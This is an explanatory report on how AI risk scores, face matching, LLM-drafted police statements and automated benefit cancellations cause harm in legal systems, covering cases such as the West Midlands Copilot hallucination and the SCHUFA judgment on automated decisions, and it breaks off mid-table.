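# Deployment context, human reliance and harm from AI in legal systems

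## The tools, the settings and how an error becomes a harm

Courts, police forces and public agencies use software for some of the work that judges, officers and caseworkers once did alone. The software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, suggests who appears in security camera footage, drafts witness statements, or stops welfare payments. People call all of it AI, although it ranges from little more than a points table to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text.

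The harm an AI tool does depends partly on its accuracy, the subject of most public argument, but also on where it is used in the legal process, how far people rely on it, and whether anyone can see its errors and challenge them. A wrong score in a file hurts nobody until somebody acts on it, and even then a colleague or a court may catch the mistake in time. Here, *output* means any score, recommendation, candidate match, draft text or decision the tool delivers, and *practitioner* means the judge, police officer, probation worker or caseworker who receives it.

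### Four kinds of tool in three settings

Risk scores are the best-studied kind of tool, and their best-known use is in the courts. A US judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may be given a Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for the courts that use it, the tool assigns points to nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. The points become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing a hearing and one for the chance of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. A local policy then matches the scores to conditions of release, but the judge can decide otherwise. The PSA uses no machine learning, which is typical of risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the research on judges and risk tools in *Man and Machine*, could identify only one instrument in use that relies on advanced machine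 learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Police use face matching software, which compares a face in one image with a store of photographs and returns the closest candidates. In Fargo, North Dakota, a camera filmed a woman withdrawing large sums with a fake military ID, and the software picked out Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. She spent months in jail. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

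Tools that write or summarise text are newer. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tested one called ADA, which turns a witness interview into a formal statement. One of its statements described a woman as of average height with brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, cite the case in a study of 15 policing tasks that language models could take on. They also report that Microsoft's Copilot gave West Midlands Police an erroneous result about a football match. Inaccurate intelligence then contributed to a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a game in 2025.

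An automatic determination takes effect without a practitioner's final decision. Such determinations are most common in public administration, because agencies there make very large numbers of similar decisions. In Australia, caseworkers use a computer system to record a finding that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for repeatedly missing appointments or other required tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how, for several years, the system then automatically cancelled the person's income support.

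The same kind of tool can be used in more than one setting. Spanish police, for example, have their own risk score, VioGén, which estimates whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an incorrect flag, such as a facial recognition match to an innocent person or a "high risk" label on a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. A false negative is a failure to flag something that is there. Both count as errors in a table of results, but in law they affect different people.

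A false positive harms the person the state detains. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a parking lot and then learned that it was stolen. Police ran the parking-lot footage through face-matching software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards put him at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. The sheriff's office disputes that the match was the deciding factor. An error like this is also a miss, because police jailed someone other than the seller.

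When a risk tool produces a false negative, the harm falls on a later victim. In January 2025 a woman named Lina told police in the Spanish town of Benalmádena that her ex-partner was threatening her. VioGén put her at "medium" risk, which meant police would follow up within 30 days, instead of within a week as they would for a "high" score. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested the ex-partner, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

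It is hard to say whether that "medium" was a false negative, because the score is a band of probability, and a medium probability is compatible with the worst happening. The score becomes a positive or a negative only when someone draws a line and attaches consequences to it, here the line between a visit within a week and one within a month. With a lower line, more women get early visits, including many who would not have been attacked again, while with a higher line the police miss more of the women in danger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same trade-off in courts, where a lower cut-off jails more harmless people and a higher one releases more dangerous ones, and they call the choice normative rather than empirical. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also treats the choices of what to predict and how to measure accuracy as normative. In Spain, budgets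 partly determine where the line is drawn. A commander in Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive each day, told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that protecting every victim would be impossible.

In the same investigation, VioGén had scored 55 (56%) of 98 women whose killings a Spanish judicial agency had reviewed as negligible or low risk. That share should be compared with the roughly 83% of all women in VioGén's active cases whose scores put them at little risk. If the scores carried no information, about 83% of the women later killed should have had low scores too. The lower share suggests that the scores carry some information, though only a little. The comparison is crude because the years differ, and the interior ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the assessment or involved a different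 partner. The ministry's own figures, which are more telling, show that 8% of the women at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk reported further harm.

### A formula for the chain

The steps from a wrong output to an injured person fit into a simple product:

$$H = N \times e \times a \times u \times S$$

In this formula, $H$ is the total harm, $N$ is the number of cases, and $e$ is the share of cases in which the output is wrong. The term $a$ is the share of wrong outputs that a practitioner acts on, and $u$ is the share of those that no downstream check catches before they take effect. A downstream check is any later step at which a person or a rule could stop the error. $S$ is the average severity of the harm. The formula is meant to aid explanation and is not an established model.

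As an invented example, suppose two tools each handle 10,000 cases and every harm is equally severe, so $S$ is 1. Tool A is wrong in 10% of cases. Practitioners are wary of it and act on only 30% of its wrong outputs, and later checks miss 20% of those. Tool B is wrong in 2% of cases. Practitioners act on 90% of its wrong outputs, and later checks miss 90% of those.

| Per 10,000 cases | Tool A | Tool B |
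|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs ($e$ = 0.10 and 0.02) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Acted on ($a$ = 0.3 and 0.9) | 300 | 180 |
| Not caught in time ($u$ = 0.2 and 0.9) | 60 | 162 |

Tool B is more accurate than Tool A but does 2.7 times as much harm. It makes a fifth as many errors, but each error is 13.5 times as likely to reach somebody (0.81 against 0.06). To do no more harm than Tool A through accuracy alone, Tool B would have to cut its error rate from 2% to about 0.7%. An agency could get the same result without changing the software by adding a check that catches two thirds of the errors practitioners act on, instead of a tenth.

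Applying the formula to real figures requires deciding what counts as a case. In a 2026 trial of live face matching, in which cameras scan passers-by for people the police already want, Western Australia's police scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police put the error rate at 0.0009%, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. That is the rate per face. The rate per alert is 3.8%, and this is the one that matters to the person stopped, because the officer decides whether to stop them after receiving an alert. Either rate gives eight wrong alerts when multiplied by the matching $N$ (faces or alerts), but multiplying the rate for one by the number of the other gives a wrong total. Neither rate includes the wanted people who walked past a camera without setting off an alert.

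False positives and false negatives also need separate totals, because they differ in how often people act on them and how often anyone notices them. Adding them together would require deciding how many weeks in jail are as bad as one violent attack, a value judgment that statistics cannot settle.

The timing of a correction also matters. Prosecutors corrected the error in Richardson's case only after 86 days, so in the formula it counts as uncaught, and the correction only limited $S$.

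### The factors move together

The product gives the right number of harms by definition, since $a$ counts only wrong outputs and $u$ counts only those on which someone acted. But an agency cannot use it to predict what happens when it changes one factor, because the others will change too.

The most likely link is that people rely more on a more accurate tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, notes that people with a more accurate system may follow everything it suggests, doing better on average but losing the ability to tell its good advice from its bad. Tools A and B could therefore be the same product before and after an upgrade. Practitioners trust the better version and stop questioning it, supervisors stop sampling its results, and harm increases.

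In a laboratory experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants with one form of AI assistance adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment used items on which confidence was low, and the task was not a legal one, so the 61% is not an estimate of $a$ for a judge or a detective. But it suggests that a value like Tool A's 0.3 would be hard to achieve by vigilance alone.

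Reliance can also fall over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* discusses research which found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when a risk score was introduced, then gradually relied on it less. Sometimes a single cause also affects several factors at once. A Spanish police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer with that caseload has less time to interview a frightened woman properly, which makes the score less reliable, and less time to question the score afterwards.

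### What people would have got wrong anyway

Whether Tool A's 60 harms per 10,000 cases are an improvement depends on how many comparable harms practitioners would have caused without it. If they would have caused 100, Tool A prevents 40 and Tool B adds 62. If they would have caused 300, both tools reduce harm.

Even that comparison overrates Tool A. Practitioners may reject 70% of its wrong outputs because they spot the mistakes, or because they ignore the tool altogether. If they ignore it, they also reject its correct outputs, and the formula leaves out the errors they then make on their own, which belong in the total. An ignored tool therefore scores very well even though it does no good.

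The human-only baseline is difficult to measure because a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem in 2018 by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. The baseline was poor, with judges releasing defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. In simulation, an algorithm making the decisions could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

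The same review also includes contrary evidence. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than the decisions of judges working without it. In a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, giving judges the PSA made no significant difference to false positives or false negatives. Kleinberg's result concerns a purpose-built algorithm deciding alone, while the trial tested a simple points table advising judges who could ignore it. The two results therefore do not really conflict, but Kleinberg's is not evidence that tools like the PSA reduce harm.

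The baseline for VioGén is weaker still. Spain's interior ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and it credits the system. A before-and-after figure cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of everything else that changed, including the police protection that comes with a case. The ministry's head of gender-violence research told the BBC that a woman's risk drops substantially once she has reported a man and is under police protection. That may well be true, but it would also be true if officers allocated protection by some other method. There has been no independent audit to settle the matter. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

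### Harm without a wrong output

A tool can cause harm, such as delay, even when $e$ is zero and the formula wrongly gives zero harm. During the ADA trial, Hertfordshire's officers had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement, which made more work for the police and for prosecutors in a system with a record backlog of Crown Court cases. This extra work arises even when every statement is perfect. An error can also damage a sound case after a check has caught it. According to Calder and colleagues, if a tool invents a detail and an officer deletes it, the draft should still go on the schedule of unused material, and the defence can use it to suggest that the witness once gave a different account.

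The Australian cancellations show a different kind of loss, in which job seekers did not get the individual decision the law required. Until April 2022 the law said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty, which could be cancellation, once a job seeker had persistently failed to meet obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that somebody had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. The official papers give the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. The agencies did not change the software, which went on cancelling payments as soon as a caseworker recorded the failure, and the caseworkers never considered whether cancellation was appropriate for that person.

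By the time the department paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had lost their income support in this way. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. Some of these people would perhaps have lost their payments even after proper consideration, but they never received the consideration they were legally entitled to, and so received no reasons that they could dispute. In December 2025 the responsible department, DEWR, announced funding for new safeguards and for compensation to people harmed by the cancellations, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

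## Where the tool sits in the process

The Australian cancellations took effect unless somebody intervened, whereas a PSA score has no effect if the judge ignores it. Regardless of their accuracy, the two systems differ in *position*, meaning the stage at which a tool's output enters a legal process, the form the output takes, and what happens to it next.

### Five questions

Five questions are enough to describe a tool's position.

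1. Stage: at what point in the case does the output enter?
2. Form: is it a number, a name, a piece of text or a decision?
3. Default: what happens if nobody acts on it?
4. Independent checks: how many later steps could catch an error without relying on the output itself?
5. Label: when someone passes the output on, can the next reader still tell that a machine made it?

The table applies them to a PSA score, a witness statement drafted by Hertfordshire's ADA, and an automatic debt notice. The answers for the debt notice assume the simplest design, in which software compares two sets of records, calculates an overpayment and sends the demand without a caseworker. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients broadly similar notices.

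| | PSA score | Draft witness statement | Automatic debt notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Release before trial | Investigation, before any charge | The agency's final decision |
| Form | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence | Prose in the witness's voice | A demand for a sum of money |
| Default | The judge decides without it | The text stays in the file | The debt stands and the agency can collect it |
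| Independent checks | The judge, after hearing the defence | The witness and the officer, from memory; cross-examination, if there is a trial | None, unless the recipient objects |
| Label | Present at the hearing | Easy to lose once the witness has signed | Often missing, since the letter comes from the agency |

A wrong debt notice, like the Australian cancellations, does harm unless someone acts against it. The draft statement can easily be mistaken for advice because an officer has to accept it, but a false sentence that nobody notices stays in the file, just as the debt stays on the account.

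The number of later checks matters less than whether they are independent, meaning that the checker looks at something other than the output. If three people in turn each go back to the original evidence and catch half of the errors that reach them, the share of errors that gets past all three (the $u$ in the formula for harm) is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If the second and third people only read what the first one approved, they may catch nothing more, which would leave $u$ at 50%. Even 12.5% is optimistic, because it assumes that an error one person has missed is no harder for the next person to spot.

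Labels matter because a reader who knows that a machine wrote something has a reason to check it. A judge knows that a PSA score comes from a points table, but other risk assessments are passed on to people who make later decisions. In England and Wales, as Calder and colleagues describe, the probation service assesses a defendant's risk for the report that a judge reads before sentencing. Prison staff may reuse that assessment when they choose the category of prison, and a parole decision involves assessing risk again. If a language model had helped fill in the original form, the prison staff would have no obvious way of knowing. By then, a score that was too high could already have helped put someone in prison who should not be there.

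### Fifteen tasks in an eight-stage system

Calder and colleagues set out to find how a new tool at one stage of criminal justice affects later stages. They divided the process in England and Wales into eight stages: community policing and offender management, intelligence, investigation, the charging decision, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. Then they looked for police work that language models could plausibly take on within five years.

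All 15 tasks chosen for the study fall in the first four stages. Community policing has one, answering officers' questions about police rules. Intelligence has five, including summarising reports and searching video for, say, a person on a bicycle. The charging decision has one, writing the summary of the case. The other eight belong to investigation, and most of them concern what witnesses say: transcribing an interview, translating it, suggesting questions, turning the transcript into a statement, or finding where several statements support each other. Many of the consequences that the study describes, however, come at trial or later.

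Of the 17 risks in the study, seven concern a tool's output, three concern its input, and seven concern evaluation and engineering. Some, such as omissions, inaccuracies and bias, are familiar from other uses of language models, while others arise from the way courts work. For example, officers who attended the same incident often write similar statements. If a model rewrites them, they may become almost identical, and a defence barrister could then suggest that the officers colluded. A model that answers questions from an outdated copy of the rules could lead an officer to breach the codes on police powers, and a court might then halt the prosecution. Magistrates who rule a piece of evidence inadmissible have already read it, and it may still influence them.

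The study illustrates these risks with 42 example impacts. Most were reached by reasoning rather than observation, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. The Hertfordshire trial does not show how often either, because its evaluation compared officers' statements with ADA's without using the same set of interviews for both.

The study's most useful idea is its definition of an adverse impact, which covers both cases that wrongly go forward and cases that are wrongly stopped.

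### One sentence added, one left out

ADA's invented sentence about a woman of average height with brown hair can illustrate both directions. The evaluation of the trial found the error. In a hypothetical alternative, the sentence remains in a signed statement and the woman is the suspect.

The statement goes first to whoever decides on the charge. For more serious offences this is the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which asks whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. If the suspect has brown hair, the statement now contains a description that fits her, and a weak case may pass the evidential test. If she is blonde, the description counts against what may be a sound case, and the CPS may drop it.

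After a charge, the prosecution serves its evidence on the defence, along with a schedule of the material it does not plan to use. The suspect's lawyer reads a statement that seems to describe her client and may advise the client to plead guilty. If the client does, nobody cross-examines the witness about the description. Even if an officer had deleted the sentence in time, the lawyer could learn of the draft from the schedule.

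The error is most likely to come out at trial, but it may then do the opposite kind of damage. If the witness tells the court that she never described anyone's hair, the defence barrister, whose job includes finding such discrepancies, can show her the statement she signed. The jury may then doubt the rest of her evidence, even if all of it is true.

Omissions can also cause harm. Calder and colleagues point out that language models' safeguards may remove swearing, although the exact words can be essential to proving an offence. If a victim reports an obscene threat and the draft says only that the man was "abusive", the CPS may charge a lesser offence, or none. If it drops the case, there is no disclosure or trial, and hardly anyone has a reason to go back to the recording. If it prosecutes, the victim may repeat the threat in court, and the defence can ask why the victim never mentioned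 it to the police.

An omission can also push a case forward. If the omitted sentence is the witness's remark that the street was dark and she saw only the man's back, her identification looks firmer than it was. The CPS charges him and his lawyer advises him on that basis, and the doubt emerges only if there is a trial and someone asks about the lighting.

In all these variants, the number of later checks depends on the path the case takes, and the error can influence that path. If a false claim leads to a guilty plea, or an omission ends the investigation, the hearing that might have exposed the error never takes place. Before that point, Calder and colleagues note, finding the error depends partly on what the interviewer and the witness remember. They also point out that officers leave things out of statements without AI, and that using a tool might make them look harder for gaps.

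### The match that never took place

The West Midlands case, which Calder and colleagues mention only briefly, is the best-documented example of a language model's false sentence being used in a real police operation. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others advise on safety at sports grounds, decided that no away fans should attend. The police had asked for the ban, which is a rare measure.

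After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from the head of the police inspectorate, lists eight inaccuracies in that report. One was the claim that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination" from a Microsoft Copilot search.

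The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of MPs questioning the police, explains how the search came about. Officers assessing a match normally look up earlier fixtures on a national football policing system, and this system held nothing about Maccabi in Britain. The club had played there, but police had recorded no incidents. One MP pointed out that the lack of records was itself informative, because it meant there had been no known trouble. Someone still looked elsewhere and came back with a fixture. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told the MPs that the result went into the senior commanders' first planning meeting, when the force still expected to host the away fans.

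From there the claim got into the written report without anyone checking it properly. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not passed through the force's own intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The most senior level of the force still approved the report.

The force then gave a series of wrong explanations. On 1 December Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had googled it. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and he replied that, as far as he had heard, it was just a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct himself, saying that the match had come from Copilot.

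In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford, the head of the force, had not misled it on purpose. It had seen evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The label identifying Copilot as the source had been lost, and Guildford could not recover it in the five weeks between the two hearings.

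### How much the invented match mattered

The invented match probably had very little to do with the ban. It appeared in the written report eight days after the group's decision. The commanders had known of it earlier, and Cooke notes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in their minds when they recommended the ban. But the sentence he quotes only gives the date of Maccabi's last match in Britain and alleges no disorder. The force changed its plans because of its account of the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and especially because of an online conversation with Dutch commanders on 1 October.

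That account had serious faults of its own. The force's report said the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. The force described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but the official Dutch reports mention only one assault on a driver. It also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. In fact, a Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group.

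These errors all make the away fans look more dangerous, whereas carelessness alone would probably have produced some mistakes in their favour. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced what the force advised and how strongly. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The committee agreed about the bias and added that the force had played down the threat to the visitors, despite intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves.

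The evidence does not clearly separate Copilot's contribution to the ban from that of the people involved. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. An AI search also produced some of the questionable information in a letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The MPs do not specify which claims these were. Copilot may therefore have contributed to the ban through claims less conspicuous than the football match it invented. Bias would have made that easier, since officers who already expected trouble had little reason to question a text that predicted it.

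People also lost track of where some claims came from when no AI was involved. The officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders took notes by hand, typed them up as an email and disposed of the originals, and nobody recorded the call. The figure of 5,000 officers now has two incompatible explanations. The Dutch say they mentioned it in connection with an Israeli match in Paris, while Guildford called it a professional assumption about several days of policing in Amsterdam. The claim about the West Ham match was different because anyone with a list of fixtures could disprove it, which is probably a large part of why the use of Copilot came to light.

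Guildford retired with immediate effect two days after Cooke's letter. According to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*, the Home Secretary had already said she no longer had confidence in him. On 26 August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. Two more senior officers face investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

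The IOPC has made no findings yet, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow. In its announcement, it says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. This is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates, unless the group's second look at the question counts as the real decision.

### Are early uses low-risk?

Many people consider a tool low-risk if it only prepares material for someone else's decision, and the EU's AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks from its rules for high-risk systems. There is a reasonable case for this view. An early error has to get past more people before it hurts anyone, and correcting a line in an intelligence file is easier than releasing a prisoner. If the later checks are independent, each one reduces the number of errors that remain, as in the example with three checkers.

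Tools used early in the process may also do work that nobody would otherwise do. Calder and colleagues give the example of searching a huge volume of video for a cyclist. The software may miss some relevant frames, but a search by hand might take several weeks, so any frame it finds could be a gain.

The West Midlands case is strong evidence on the other side. The invented match came in at about the earliest possible point, during background research for a planning meeting. It then got past the senior commanders, the approval of the written report and the advisory group itself. The committee blamed the group for failing to challenge the police, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record, but it recognised that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Their reluctance is understandable, because a body that includes the police so that they can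 supply intelligence has neither the staff nor the mandate to gather it again. Prosecutors are in a similar position when they work from a witness's statement rather than the interview.

A claim can also gain authority as people pass it on, even if no one adds evidence. One of the officers, Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, told the MPs that "information" is anything available to the police, while "intelligence" is information that someone has assessed. By that definition the West Ham match was never intelligence, but it went to the advisory group in a report of the force's information and intelligence. People can also mistake a copy of a claim for independent evidence of it. The written report of 24 October repeated inaccurate statements from the letter of 10 October, and a reader who did not know where those statements came from could easily have thought the two documents corroborated each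 other.

Using a tool early in the process therefore lowers the risk only if someone later goes back to the evidence. Video search does fairly well, at least for the frames it returns, because an officer who looks at a frame is looking at the evidence. A generated statement does worse because a prosecutor can read all of it without hearing the interview. An agency deciding how cautious to be would do better to consider the most serious decision the output could influence before anyone compares it with its source, because the stage at which a tool enters is a poor guide to the risk.

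The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, recommends that chief constables set up robust quality checks on any intelligence produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that new guidance for advisory groups ask members to declare when they have used AI tools and to treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work.

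A ban offers limited protection, given the evidence that the use of Copilot was already unauthorised. Declarations have the same weakness, because they depend on the person who typed the query admitting it. Verification avoids this problem if it covers every claim, not only declared ones. Checking West Ham's fixtures for November 2023 would have exposed the error whether it came from Copilot, Google or an officer's memory.

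## When advice counts as a decision in law

Most of the tools described so far formally give advice, but if the person with the final say nearly always accepts a tool's output, the tool may in effect be making the decision. A benefits officer who approves 200 recommendations a day without opening a file may have full legal power to reject any of them, but the applicants are still getting the software's decision.

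Legal duties often depend on whether software makes a decision or only advises the person who does. Under EU data protection law, people subject to an automated decision generally have the right to have a human look at their case, to give their own view and to contest the result. They can also ask for information about the logic involved. These rights do not apply if the software only advises, so organisations have an incentive to call their software advisory. Courts and legislators have had to settle when that description is accurate.

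### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading case on its scope concerns a private credit score. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the decisions and it only informed them.

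A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that it was.

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
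2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its explanatory text says that a decision may include a "measure", so the word is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
3. SCHUFA calculates this probability automatically. If the score is the decision, it is therefore a solely automated one.
4. The score affects the person significantly because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases.
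5. Producing the score is therefore itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

The judges also argued from the purpose of the law. If the score were only a preparatory act, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to give one, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

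Such scores can still be legal. Article 22 allows an automated decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law.

The third step is surprising because the Court treated the decision as having happened before the score reached the bank, although the word "solely" seems to make what the bank's staff do relevant. The staff's behaviour matters only at the fourth step, as evidence of the score's effect. The legal test therefore depends on actual reliance. The same score is a decision if lenders nearly always follow it, but may be mere information if they treat it as one item among many. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, also interprets the judgment as depending on this finding of fact.

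One drawback is that SCHUFA's legal duties now depend on what its clients do with its scores. But the alternative seems worse, because two companies could avoid Article 22 just by splitting the work between them.

It is less clear how far the judgment extends to public bodies. An agency that calculates its own scores knows how it calculated them, so the argument about missing explanations is weaker, but the argument about the score's effect is unchanged. Police forces and criminal courts mostly handle personal data under a separate EU directive, whose Article 11 contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions. The same reasoning could plausibly apply there, but the SCHUFA judgment interprets only the GDPR.

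### What would prove strong reliance

The CJEU took the finding of reliance from the German court, so it did not have to weigh any evidence itself. It also set no threshold for how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it.

The finding also concerned only what happens after a low score. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still examine everyone else carefully. The most relevant figure is therefore how often practitioners accept unfavourable outputs, which can differ a lot from how often they accept outputs in general. Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off would also be informative. If the two groups are almost identical but the office refuses far more of those just below, the score is probably the reason.

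An organisation's rules and training are also evidence. Dutch probation workers have to use risk algorithms when they advise courts. One, OxRec, uses facts such as age, sex and criminal record to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The training material says that the algorithms only support the worker's judgment. But in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate found that the probation service encouraged staff in some situations to adopt the result. An internal podcast told them that their judgment without OxRec was no better than a coin toss. Staff also learned too little about how OxRec works to recognise when its results were less reliable.

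This shows pressure to rely on the score, which is weaker evidence than actual reliance. The Dutch inspectorate did not examine how much OxRec, in use since 2018, had influenced the service's advice, or how much weight prosecutors and courts gave that advice. An argument modelled on SCHUFA would need both facts.

It also matters how long practitioners spend on a case, whether they open the file, and whether they must give written reasons for departing from the output but can accept it with one click. The agency has most of this information, but a person challenging a refusal usually has only the decision letter.

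### The British test

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A parallel amendment covers the police.

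British law restricts automated decisions less than the GDPR does. For most kinds of personal data, an organisation may now automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already used the word "meaningful" in its guidance. Its guidance on AI under the old law said that reviewers should weigh the output against other information and have the authority and competence to depart from it. Routinely applying the output was not enough.

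The British test and SCHUFA could lead to different results when an official studies every file but agrees with nearly every score. The official is meaningfully involved, yet low scores still almost always end in refusal, as in SCHUFA. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, though they may take account of it. It is unclear how they would treat a score that one organisation produces and another uses.

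### Three departures in a hundred

Suppose a benefits office uses software that scores each application and recommends granting or refusing it. Officials may reject the recommendation, and do so in 3 of every 100 cases. Is the software making the decisions?

There is a strong case that the recommendation counts as a decision. Someone who knows only the recommendation can predict the outcome with 97% accuracy. SCHUFA's scores counted as decisions even though its clients, too, were free to ignore them. If three departures were enough to make the recommendation mere advice, an agency could escape the rules by having someone reverse an occasional case. An applicant who wants to know why the office refused her may also find that the only reasons are those behind the score.

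The reply is that a high agreement rate doesn't show how much officials rely on the software, because a good tool and a careful official are looking at the same facts and will agree most of the time. Measuring that reliance requires knowing what the officials would have decided without the software. Suppose they reach the recommended result in 97 of 100 cases. If they would have reached it in 95 cases anyway, seeing the recommendations changed between 2 and 8 decisions. If they would have reached it in only 70, the recommendations changed between 27 and 33.

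It also matters which recommendations the officials reject. Suppose the software recommends refusal in 20 of the 100 cases. If all three departures are in the applicant's favour, officials have rejected 15% of the recommended refusals. If all three go the other way, the office has refused everyone the software recommended refusing, plus three more people. The second office looks much more like the banks in SCHUFA.

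Agreement in 97% of cases does not prove that officials rely on the score, but the office could still fall under Article 22. The CJEU's reasoning did not depend on whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, and an official who accepts good advice without reading the file is still drawing strongly on it. The office would need evidence that its officials examine applications themselves. It would help if the three departures rested on facts the software did not have, such as a stay in hospital, and if officials had enough time to look for such facts in the other 97 cases. Without that evidence, and assuming officials rarely reject recommended refusals, a court following SCHUFA would probably treat the score as the decision, and a British court would probably find no meaningful human involvement.

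### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and largely avoids the need to prove reliance. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and classification depends on the purpose intended by the provider, usually the developer. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among others. The table lists the most relevant entries.

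| Area | High-risk uses | Examples that are not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
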